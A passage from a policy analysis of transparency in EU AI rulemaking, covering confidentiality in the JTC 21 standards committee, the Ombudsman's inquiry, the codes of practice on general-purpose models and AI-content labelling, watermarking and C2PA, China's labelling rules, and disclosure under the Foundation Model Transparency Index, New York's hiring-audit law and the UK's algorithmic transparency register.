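Neither count measures influence. Three company engineers who work on a draft full-time can write more of it than 30 academics who join one call a month. A consultant might be working for a bank, a software vendor or a regulator, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients. A record of who proposed each change to a draft and whether the group accepted it would be better evidence. If vendors proposed most of the changes that weakened the display requirement, their 40% share of the seats would understate their influence.

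The Commission considers it reasonable for industry to play a central part in writing the standards, because the work requires highly technical people and companies are the main users of the standards. But applicants refused with the help of AI are also affected by the standards, even though they are not "users" in the Commission's sense.

### What the confidentiality rules cover

Under the internal regulations of CEN and CENELEC, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in their work. Experts also assign the exploitation rights in their contributions to the two organisations, but can still use their own text as long as this doesn't harm the exploitation of the common work.

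Officers start each meeting by presenting a code of conduct that covers what people say there. Participants may use information they hear, but if it isn't in the official minutes, they need consent to reveal who provided it or whom that person works for. The vendor's employee could probably tell a journalist that somebody had argued against a third factor, but not that the person worked for a competitor.

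The European Commission (2025) said that the membership list and the minutes cannot be shared with the public because of data protection and copyright. It added that anyone can register with their national body and ask to take part. So the applicant could read the minutes if she became a standards expert, but she would then have to follow the same confidentiality rules.

Data protection justifies withholding experts' e-mail addresses, but not the number of experts who work for software vendors, banks or universities. Copyright protects the wording of documents, so it doesn't justify withholding which companies sent someone to a meeting. The Commission later invoked the standards bodies' commercial interests. These are a stronger reason to withhold drafts, which national bodies sell, but attendance lists have little commercial value.

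A better argument for some secrecy is candour. An engineer is more likely to admit that a product fails a proposed test if the remark won't appear in a newspaper. That would justify minutes that don't attribute remarks to individuals, but not hiding which companies were present.

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory used EU law on access to documents to ask the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that SBS leads. In August the Commission department responsible replied that it held no documents showing the affiliations, which is plausible, since the platform doesn't list employers. It also said that it didn't receive the agendas and minutes directly. That is odd, because the Commission had written in January that minutes go onto the platform after each meeting, and it later told the Ombudsman that five officials from the unit supervising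 the AI Act and a few colleagues elsewhere have access to the committee's folders there. In a 2025 report on its legal duties, CEN adds that the Commission has permanent access to draft standards.

EU access law covers documents that an institution holds, so the dispute depends on whether officials "hold" a file they can open on somebody else's platform. Corporate Europe Observatory was entitled to ask the Commission to review the refusal but didn't, so its request didn't settle the point.

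CEN and CENELEC say they have done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards. They cite a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter that ETUC coordinates, which had about 500 subscribers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. These sources are useful for following dates and the status of projects, but they don't show why a working group chose one clause over another.

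### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions and has no power over private associations such as CEN and CENELEC. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore filed its complaint of 16 July 2025 against the Commission, asking for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise it on policy. Under such rules, the Commission would have to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their interests and clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests.

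The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* summarises the complaint and describes the first step, a list of questions to the Commission. The 13 questions covered the Commission's monitoring, the secrecy of the process and the balance of interests. She also demanded to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

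In its reply of February 2026, the Commission refused to apply its expert-group rules. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that requirement to the committee would exclude anyone whose employer makes AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a convincing reason not to copy the rules in full, but publishing the names of experts' employers wouldn't exclude anybody, and disclosure is a common way to handle unavoidable conflicts of interest. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, and that the rules of private organisations were their own affair.

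The European Ombudsman wrote back on 30 April 2026 that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work, but that important questions about openness remained. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about work in progress.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that finished standards undergo a meaningful substantive review before approval, and that the Commission is working to increase civil society participation. She encouraged the Commission to "use the means at its disposal to encourage" standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do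 so.

In the announcement two days later, under a headline about enhancing transparency, the European Ombudsman said she had asked the Commission to "ensure" action by the organisations developing the standards, which is much stronger than encouraging it. Neither version binds the Commission, because the Ombudsman can't issue orders, and the finding of no maladministration makes it easier for the Commission to do little.

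In a future standardisation request, the Commission could require CEN and CENELEC to publish a version of their six-monthly reports, with the number of experts from each type of employer. They could decline the request, but they also receive EU grants, and the Commission could presumably attach conditions on openness to those grants. Publishing totals would be a sensible place to start because it would not reveal anyone's identity or any draft text.

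### Legislation under the same test

The applicant could put the same questions to the people who wrote the AI Act. The words "sufficiently transparent" appear in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, which is free online. The right to an explanation in Article 86 wasn't in that proposal. The European Parliament added it in June 2023, in public amendments that also entitled people to an explanation of "the related input data".

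Article 86 of the final Act doesn't mention input data. This is a loss for someone whose file still lists a debt she paid off years ago, because an explanation of the data might have revealed the error. She can't easily find out who insisted on the cut. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission settled the final text in trilogues, which are closed meetings without published minutes, so this stage of EU lawmaking is about as hard to watch as a JTC 21 working group.

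Yet she can see much more before and after the trilogues. She can compare the published versions to see what was cut. She also knows which members of Parliament led the negotiations, and can look up how each member voted on the final text. She can't compare early versions of a standard, because those drafts are confidential and the first one she can normally get is the one at public enquiry.

Lobbying is harder to compare. Commissioners and members of Parliament have to publish many of their meetings with lobbyists, although the entries give little detail about what was discussed. In JTC 21, a company may not need to lobby the author of a clause, because the author may be its employee. But that employee has to defend the clause in front of competitors and perhaps an expert from ANEC, whereas a lobbyist can meet an official alone. The standards committee may therefore hear more disagreement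 than a Commissioner's office does, although the public doesn't hear it.

Lawmaking doesn't always meet its own standards of openness either. Reuters' *EU Watchdog Accuses Commission of Lack of Transparency in 'Urgent' Proposals* reports a complaint by eight organisations that the Commission had proposed weaker sustainability rules after private meetings with industry lobbyists, without first consulting the public. In November 2025, the Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared urgent proposals. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making* says officials used the "urgent" label to set aside parts of the usual process, including public consultations and impact assessments. ClientEarth, one of the complainants, says the Commission admitted transparency failures the following February.

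The Ombudsman criticised the Commission over lawmaking and a year later cleared it over AI standards. These findings do not show that standard-setting is more open. In the lawmaking cases, the Commission had departed from its own published rules on consultation and evidence. No comparable rule requires it to open JTC 21's meetings to the public, so the Ombudsman could clear it even though the meetings stayed closed.

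The European Commission's expert groups show that a technical committee can work more openly. In a reply to an earlier inquiry, the Commission counted about 660 groups and 460 sub-groups on a public register. EUbusiness reports that the rules require Commission departments to make available agendas, "complete and meaningful minutes" and the experts' submissions. Compliance isn't perfect, and the European Ombudsman has asked the Commission to publish its internal guidelines on the rules and to list in the minutes any documents it withholds, so that people can request them.

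The Commission's expert groups only give advice, while a standard from the JTC 21 committee can shift the burden of proof in a dispute with an authority. Yet JTC 21 has to disclose less about its work than the expert groups do. The Commission says this is because it runs the expert groups but not JTC 21.

| What the applicant might ask | JTC 21 | EU legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Who worked on the text? | National bodies are known, individual experts and their employers are not | Lead negotiators are known, the author of each phrase often isn't |
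| When can I read a draft? | At public enquiry, usually for a fee | When the Commission makes its proposal, for free |
| Who argued for what? | Confidential | Largely public in Parliament, closed in trilogues |
| Which companies were involved? | No public list | Many meetings with lobbyists are on record, with little detail |
| Who took the final vote? | National standards bodies | Members of Parliament, by name, and national governments |

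Keeping the minutes secret also makes the public enquiry less useful. Suppose the working group limited the display to two factors because loan officers in a vendor's trial ignored the third. A consumer organisation that knew this could point out that the trial involved only 12 officers, or run its own trial. If it sees only the draft, it can object that two factors are too few, but it has to guess why the group chose two.

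## Codes of practice between law and standard

In two areas, the EU has used codes of practice provided for in the AI Act instead of waiting for standards from JTC 21. A code of practice is a voluntary document that sets out how companies can meet certain duties. Independent experts draw it up with the Commission's help. One code covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and the other covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. Each took a year or less to write, but following a code gives a company weaker legal protection than following a cited standard.

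Both codes could matter for the refused applicant's letter if the bank buys an assistant that uses a large language model to draft its refusals. The model's developer must give the assistant's vendor information about the model, and the vendor must in principle make sure that software can recognise the letters as AI-generated.

### Who writes a code

The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the AI Act, organises the drafting of the codes and appoints the experts who lead it. In July 2024 it invited companies, academics and civil society groups to help with the code on general-purpose models. A consultation drew 427 responses, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary at the end of September. Thirteen unpaid experts wrote three public drafts and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Six experts led the drafting of the labelling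 code through three rounds of consultation, according to the European Commission.

A JTC 21 working group needs near-unanimous agreement, but the experts who wrote the first code could adopt a measure that most participants opposed, and sometimes did.

Model developers had better access to these experts than anyone else because they met them in separate workshops. Other participants mostly had to rely on written comments and on plenaries where few people could speak. The Act also favours developers, since under it they can be invited to take part in the drafting, while others may only "support the process". This is partly defensible, because the code would achieve little if no developers signed it.

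Outsiders could still follow more of the work than they can in JTC 21. They could read every draft for free, and the European Commission published a list of participants for the labelling code. But they can't easily find out who persuaded the experts to drop a particular sentence. The chairs of the first code signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing drafting details without the AI Office's approval until July 2030.

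### What a signature is worth

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes harmonised standards as "similar to the codes of practice" because both are practical tools for companies. But they differ when an authority disagrees with the company. Parliament and the Council noted in the July 2026 regulation amending the Act that codes have "limited legal effect" and don't grant a presumption of conformity.

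An authority might find the letter-writing assistant's markings too easy to remove. If the vendor followed the code, it can present that as evidence of compliance. The authority can weigh that evidence against its own tests, without the burden of proof it would bear if the vendor had followed a cited standard.

A code helps signatories in this way only once the Commission has found it adequate, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. Until July 2026 the Commission could also approve a code by formal act and give it general validity throughout the EU. The legislators removed that power, reasoning that a document with so little legal effect didn't need formal approval. If the Commission finds a labelling code inadequate, it can still impose common rules, much as it can adopt common specifications when a standard is missing.

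Companies nevertheless have good reasons to sign. In the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the AI Office tells signatories that enforcement will focus on whether they adhere to the code. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own measures are adequate, and for labelling, the authorities of different member states assess this separately. A small vendor that sells its assistant in ten member states might therefore have to justify its measures to authorities in all ten.

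### General-purpose models

Article 53 of the EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. They must document how they trained and tested the model and give this documentation to authorities on request. They must also provide information about the model to companies that build products on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the documentation or the information for companies, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

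The vendor of the letter-writing assistant builds on the developer's model, so it can ask the developer what the model is suitable for and what its limits are. The applicant has no such right. She can read the public summary, which might tell her that the model learned from news sites and online forums, but this won't help her understand why the bank refused her.

The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The main tool of the transparency chapter is the Model Documentation Form, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The form covers the model's size and design, its licence, the origin of its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Each entry is marked as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. When one of these companies requests further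 information, signatories normally have 14 days to answer. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing the documented information but doesn't require them to do so.

For loan scoring, Article 13 still lacks something like a form with fixed fields and named recipients. An outsider with access could quickly see whether a developer had filled in every field, but not whether the entries were true.

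The Act listed the public training-data summary among the subjects a code might cover, but the Commission wrote the template for the summary itself and kept it separate from the code. It published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty applied. Because the template is separate, every developer subject to the duty has to use it, including those that refuse to sign the code.

In the template, developers report the approximate amount of text, images and other data, and the main sources, such as public datasets, licensed collections, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped websites, a large developer must name the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took. A small one may name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large developer scraped two million domains, it would have to name 200,000. A newspaper's site would probably appear on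 that list, but the owner of a small blog could not tell from it whether the blog had been scraped.

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. In September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It isn't clear why the number fell, though no large developer seems to have left. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, were not on the list.

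During the first year the Commission couldn't fine a developer for ignoring Article 53. The AI Office's full powers of investigation and enforcement have applied since 2 August 2026, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes. The office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and propose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were already on the market in August 2025, the rules become enforceable only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

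The Act treats the code as a stopgap until a harmonised standard exists, but the Commission had not requested one for these models by October 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission wanted to test the code first, and that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030.

### Two duties to label

Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. It also requires deployers to visibly label deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The labelling duty for text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

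These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. The maximum fine is the same as for general-purpose models, according to figures from the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The bank's refusal letter would need a machine-readable mark, but probably not a visible label, since a letter to one applicant doesn't inform the public. The applicant would have to check the file for the mark to find out that AI wrote the letter. If the bank sent it on paper, she might have no mark to check.

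The European Commission's guidelines set out what the duties cover, and the code explains how to meet them. The Commission published the final code on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) followed on 20 July, 13 days before the duties applied.

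Part of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) reads much like a standard. The code uses "will" for measures that signatories must take, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. For images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs, providers generally have to add both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. A watermark alone is enough for plain text, which can't carry metadata.

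### How signed metadata works

The code doesn't name a technology for signed metadata, but IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, says only C2PA meets the criteria. C2PA is a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry consortium whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The code therefore seems to steer companies towards a privately written specification that no formal standards body had to approve, although anyone can read it for free.

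Fake payslips show what C2PA can do for a bank. A fraudster asks an image generator for a payslip, and the generator attaches a record to the file in four steps:

1. It writes down where the image came from, for instance "created by an AI system on 3 December".
2. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image.
3. It signs the statement and the hash with a secret key that belongs to the developer.
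4. It stores the signed record in the file, together with a certificate that identifies the signer.

The bank's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature against the certificate. If both match, the bank knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the image since. If someone crops the image in a program that supports C2PA, the program can add a second signed record that refers to the first.

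The fraudster can defeat all this with a screenshot, because the new file doesn't contain the record. The legal publisher Mondaq notes that metadata can also disappear when people copy, reformat or re-upload content. The bank can't learn anything from a missing record, since most genuine payslips don't have one either. A valid signature doesn't prove that the signed statement is true. If the fraudster displays the fake payslip on a monitor and photographs it with a camera that supports C2PA, the bank receives a photograph with a valid signature.

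### How watermarks work

A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, the generator makes tiny changes to many pixels, which people can't see but a detector can recognise. The mark may therefore survive a screenshot or moderate compression.

Text offers less room to hide a watermark. One common method uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves at each step, and the generator slightly favours green words. A person who doesn't know the key will choose green words about half the time, so a 200-word text will contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. If the detector finds 130, chance is a very unlikely explanation, since it would produce that many in fewer than one in 50,000 such texts.

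In a 40-word refusal letter, the same 65% share is 26 green words, compared with the 20 expected by chance. A detector with a threshold of 26 would wrongly flag about 4% of human-written letters of that length. Bontcheva and colleagues exempt very short text from watermarking. For plain text above 200 tokens (words or parts of words), they require a watermark but accept that it may be less reliable. They also let providers restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts such as authorities, journalists and researchers, so the applicant might be unable to check a refusal sent in the body of an email.

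Anyone can weaken a text watermark by paraphrasing, because the new words no longer follow the watermark's key. Attackers may also copy a watermark onto genuine content to discredit it. Neither a watermark nor signed metadata helps if a fraudster uses a model that doesn't add them. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, software for detecting unmarked AI content was not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements when the code appeared.

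Detectors also differ between developers, so the bank might have to submit a payslip to a dozen detectors and still miss the right one. Signatories therefore have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared detection service or a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

### Where the code stops short of a test

The code requires providers to test their marks against cropping, compression, screenshots, translation, printing and scanning, and deliberate attacks. They must demonstrate "low error rates", but the code sets no threshold. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers can use their own. Two testers could therefore disagree about whether the same watermark passes.

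The missing number could matter a great deal to honest applicants. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 genuine payslips and 50 fakes a month, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It flags 45 fakes and 100 genuine payslips, so more than two thirds of the applicants it flags are honest. A provider could call a 1% error rate low, and under the code an authority would have no figure to dispute that.

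### China's combination of rules and standard

China specified more of these details and made them compulsory. In September 2024 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft labelling rules, and a draft national standard came out alongside them. The final standard, GB 45438-2025, followed in February 2025, and the regulator and three other government bodies issued the final rules in March. Both took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before Article 50.

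The rules require visible or audible labels on content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the metadata of generated files. Platforms must look for the metadata and warn users when they find it. The standard specifies that the characters in an image's label must be at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side, and that a label at the start of a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds.

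The Chinese system is stricter about adding labels than about making them durable. It encourages watermarks but doesn't require them, and the metadata doesn't need a digital signature. A screenshot that crops out the visible label could therefore remove both the label and the metadata.

China's rules also make it easier for the authorities to trace content, since the metadata must identify the service provider and include a number for the item. Users can ask for a copy without a visible label, but the provider then has to keep related logs for at least six months. The European code makes logging optional and contains no general commitment to record users' prompts. European legislators could adopt China's fixed label sizes without its tracing rules.

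### Speed, and what the EU gave up for it

The table again gives durations in calendar months. Those for China exclude work done before the public drafts, so they aren't directly comparable with the European ones.

| Instrument | Start | Final text | Time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for general-purpose models | Call for participants, July 2024 | July 2025 | 12 months | Voluntary means of showing compliance |
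| Training-data template | Consultation, July 2024 | July 2025 | 12 months | Compulsory |
| Labelling code | Call for participants, September 2025 | June 2026 | 9 months | Voluntary means of showing compliance |
| Article 50 guidelines | Consultation, September 2025 | July 2026 | 10 months | The Commission's interpretation, not binding on courts |
| China's labelling rules | Public draft, September 2024 | March 2025 | 6 months | Compulsory |
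| GB 45438-2025 | Public draft, September 2024 | February 2025 | 5 months | Compulsory |

By comparison, EN 18286 took 38 months, and the transparency standard for high-risk systems is still unfinished. The labelling code was faster partly because a few experts can settle a dispute that a consensus committee would have to keep discussing. The code could also leave error rates open, whereas the Commission's checklist for standards requires reproducible tests.

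Companies still had little time to prepare. The code for general-purpose models came out 23 days before the duties it covered took effect, and the labelling code came out 53 days before its duties did. The public drafts helped. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the first draft of the labelling code appeared in December 2025. But companies couldn't be sure which measures the final versions would keep.

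Critics can fairly object that codes bypass both Parliament and the standards bodies. Neither Parliament nor the Council proposed codes of practice in its version of the AI Act. The idea entered during the closed trilogues, apparently from a paper in which France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of these models. Neither members of Parliament nor the national standards bodies voted on the text of either code. The AI Office chose the chairs and advised them on the first code, and the Commission, which includes the AI Office, then judged the result.

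In defence of the codes, Parliament and the Council voted for both the duties and the use of codes to explain them. Without the codes, companies would have had only the text of Articles 50 and 53 to guide them. A code's weak legal effect also suits its limited mandate, since no authority has to presume that thirteen appointed experts interpreted the law correctly.

Meta's behaviour suggests that signing is voluntary in practice, at least for a company of its size. It refused to sign the first code but signed the second, as Reinisch (2026) announced in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. About 190 organisations had signed the labelling code by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission says that about half were small and recent companies. Those companies have fewer resources to justify a method of their own, so their signatures are weaker evidence of free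 choice.

The argument from urgency is convincing for labelling, where the duties had a fixed date and the code was ready before then. For general-purpose models, it gets weaker each year the Commission doesn't request a standard. If the general-purpose code is still the main instrument in 2030, it will have been a stopgap for five years, and the Commission should have to explain why neither Parliament nor a standards body has approved its content.

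The EU made no comparable attempt for loan scoring, although the Digital Omnibus lists codes of practice among the tools that could help companies comply with the high-risk rules. If the Commission had started a code when JTC 21 missed its first deadline in April 2025, the code could, judging by this record, have been ready by the spring of 2026. More than a year before Article 13 applies, the bank could then have asked the vendor for a completed form with error rates for each group of borrowers and a description of how the tool produces its reasons, though the vendor wouldn't have gained a presumption of conformity.

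## What each route has made organisations disclose

A form for loan scoring would have helped the bank only if vendors filled it in properly. Three cases from other fields show what organisations have published under different kinds of pressure. Researchers have graded AI developers on voluntary disclosure, New York City has required employers to publish audits of hiring software, and the British government has told its departments to publish records of the algorithms they use.

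### A voluntary scorecard for AI developers

Since 2023, academics from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have graded the transparency of companies that build foundation models, the large models that other companies build their products on. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), aimed to encourage developers to share more information. The index isn't a formal standard, and the only penalty for ignoring it is a possible bad grade.

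The team defines 100 indicators, chooses companies, gathers what they have disclosed, and awards a point for each indicator a company satisfies. Companies can respond before the team settles the final scores. Two of the indicators are whether a developer discloses how much energy it used to build the model and whether it discloses how it pays the people who produce its training data. Points are for disclosure rather than good conduct, so a developer that reported very high energy use would still get the point for energy.

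| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public sources the team searched | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports the companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, the team's own research on 6 | 41 | 95 |

Part of the rise in scores in 2024 came from new disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies used their 2024 reports to publish information they had kept private, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. Some of the other gains were easier to earn, such as points for stating that they had used no human labour to create training data.

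The fall in the average score in 2025 looks worse than it was. The team scored four companies for the first time, and all did badly, with DeepSeek getting 32 points, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them the average would have been about 49, and the drop roughly half as large. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team also rewrote the indicators and made several of them stricter. A company could therefore lose points without withdrawing any information, which is the index's main weakness as a measure of change over time.

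There are clearer signs that companies are disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, so the index measures willingness to take part as well as openness.

Six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to advertise its model. A bank comparing two models would want to know this, since a model trained on the test questions will look better than it is.

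IBM's 95 points show that a developer can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other companies, perhaps because business customers ask for documentation before they buy. Signatories of the EU's code for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than other companies, mainly in areas such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the code increased disclosure, because companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

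### The uptake of formal standards

Organisations that apply a formal transparency standard such as IEEE 7001 or ISO/IEC 12792 are much harder to count. A vendor can buy the document and follow it internally without telling anyone. The ISO/IEC taxonomy is also only a year old. Sales figures would include copies bought by law firms and competitors that had no plans to apply the standard.

A claim to follow IEEE 7001 would reveal little either, because the standard's threshold is low. A useful survey would have to collect vendors' transparency profiles and check them against the products. The index is therefore only a substitute for such a survey. It shows how companies respond to a detailed list of disclosures that they may ignore, but its 13 companies are among the most closely watched in the world, and a small maker of loan software has much less to fear from a bad grade.

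### New York's hiring law

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021. After two delays, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection put it into effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

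The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio for women is 38/50, or 0.76. By a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves further investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer using this tool can comply by publishing that ratio.

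For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute had 155 students search for these documents from 391 employers in October and November 2023. Acting like job seekers, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked everything the students had found.

Eighteen of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a wider count of only 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months.

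The study can't show whether the 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so if two companies use identical software, the one that says its recruiters give the score less weight doesn't have to publish an audit. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law, is outside its scope or doesn't use such software, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

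Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The bank could similarly fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR if the loan officer considers each case seriously enough.

The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't submit applications, and the law lets employers send the notice directly to applicants, so the students couldn't see notices sent that way.

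The published audits were suspiciously favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Those clients had a financial reason to withhold the results. The researchers put the maximum fine at USD 547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.76 would be useful evidence in one.

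The law was exact about the calculation, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring process. They also leave the auditor, or a standards body, to decide how to get access to the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence. A technical standard on audit methods could fill this kind of gap. It wouldn't have helped with the missing audits, though, because an employer that considers itself outside the law has no reason to consult the standard.

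### What the city's enforcers missed

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings.

The department relied on complaints. When the auditors tested the city's 311 hotline by calling with questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Even if every call had got through, there might not have been many complaints, since applicants who can't tell whether an employer uses a covered tool don't know they have anything to report.

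The auditors also repeated the department's review of the published audits of 32 companies. The department had identified one problem, while the auditors identified at least 17 potential violations. The group is small for a city of New York's size, but both reviews used the same documents, so the companies' behaviour can't explain the difference. According to the audit, department staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

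The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a tougher approach under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with algorithmic decision-making among the early priorities. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now, though law firms sell such advice and have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent. The findings from 2023 to 2025 describe the law under weak enforcement, and better enforcement may produce quite different numbers.

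### The British government's register

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a standard mainly in name, because civil servants wrote it and no standards body had to agree to it. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* provides a template, guidance and a single public repository. A record starts with a short summary for general readers, followed by more detailed sections on who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into a decision, what model and data it uses, and what risks the organisation has identified.

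UK public bodies could publish algorithmic transparency records voluntarily from the start of 2022. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to publish them. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 53 new records in the 12 months to May 2025, for a total of 59. That implies public bodies published six records in more than two years up to May 2024, and about one a week over the following year.

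The number has since more than doubled. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a page on the OECD's AI policy site, reports 125 published records as of about April 2026. It adds that departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the tools they had identified as in scope in March 2025. Tesseract Academy's unofficial count, *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, has 136 records from 73 public bodies.

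The order alone did not produce the records. The Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* quotes Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for getting departments to use the standard, as saying that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records". The team therefore drew up a plan for working with departments. The government opened a new repository in March 2024, so the figure of six may leave out older records that bodies had published elsewhere.

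Like the New York figures, the British ones don't include the total number of tools that should have been disclosed. The duty covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, but the target only required records for tools that had been "identified", so a tool that nobody identified doesn't count as missing. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows bodies to withhold information that could, for example, harm law enforcement or somebody's commercial interests, or help people game a process. All three exemptions could probably apply to fraud-detection software bought from a vendor.

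### What explains the differences

| | Developers' index | New York hiring law | UK recording standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | None | City law | Government policy for central departments |
| Precise part | 100 indicators | The impact ratio | A template and one place to publish |
| Left to the organisation | Whether to answer | Whether the law applies | Which tools it identifies |
| Pressure to comply | Publicity | Complaints and fines, with weak enforcement at first | Ministers' backing and a central team |
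| Disclosure | Average of 41 out of 100 in 2025 | 18 audits from 391 employers in 2023 | From 6 records to 59 in a year, then at least 125 |
| Main weakness | Indicators and companies changed | Nobody knows how many employers the law covered | Nobody knows how many tools exist |

No study compares legislation and standards under similar conditions, and these cases differ in too many ways to provide that comparison. AI developers protect commercial secrets, New York employers fear lawsuits, and British departments answer to the government that gave the order. None of the three documents came from a formal standards body.

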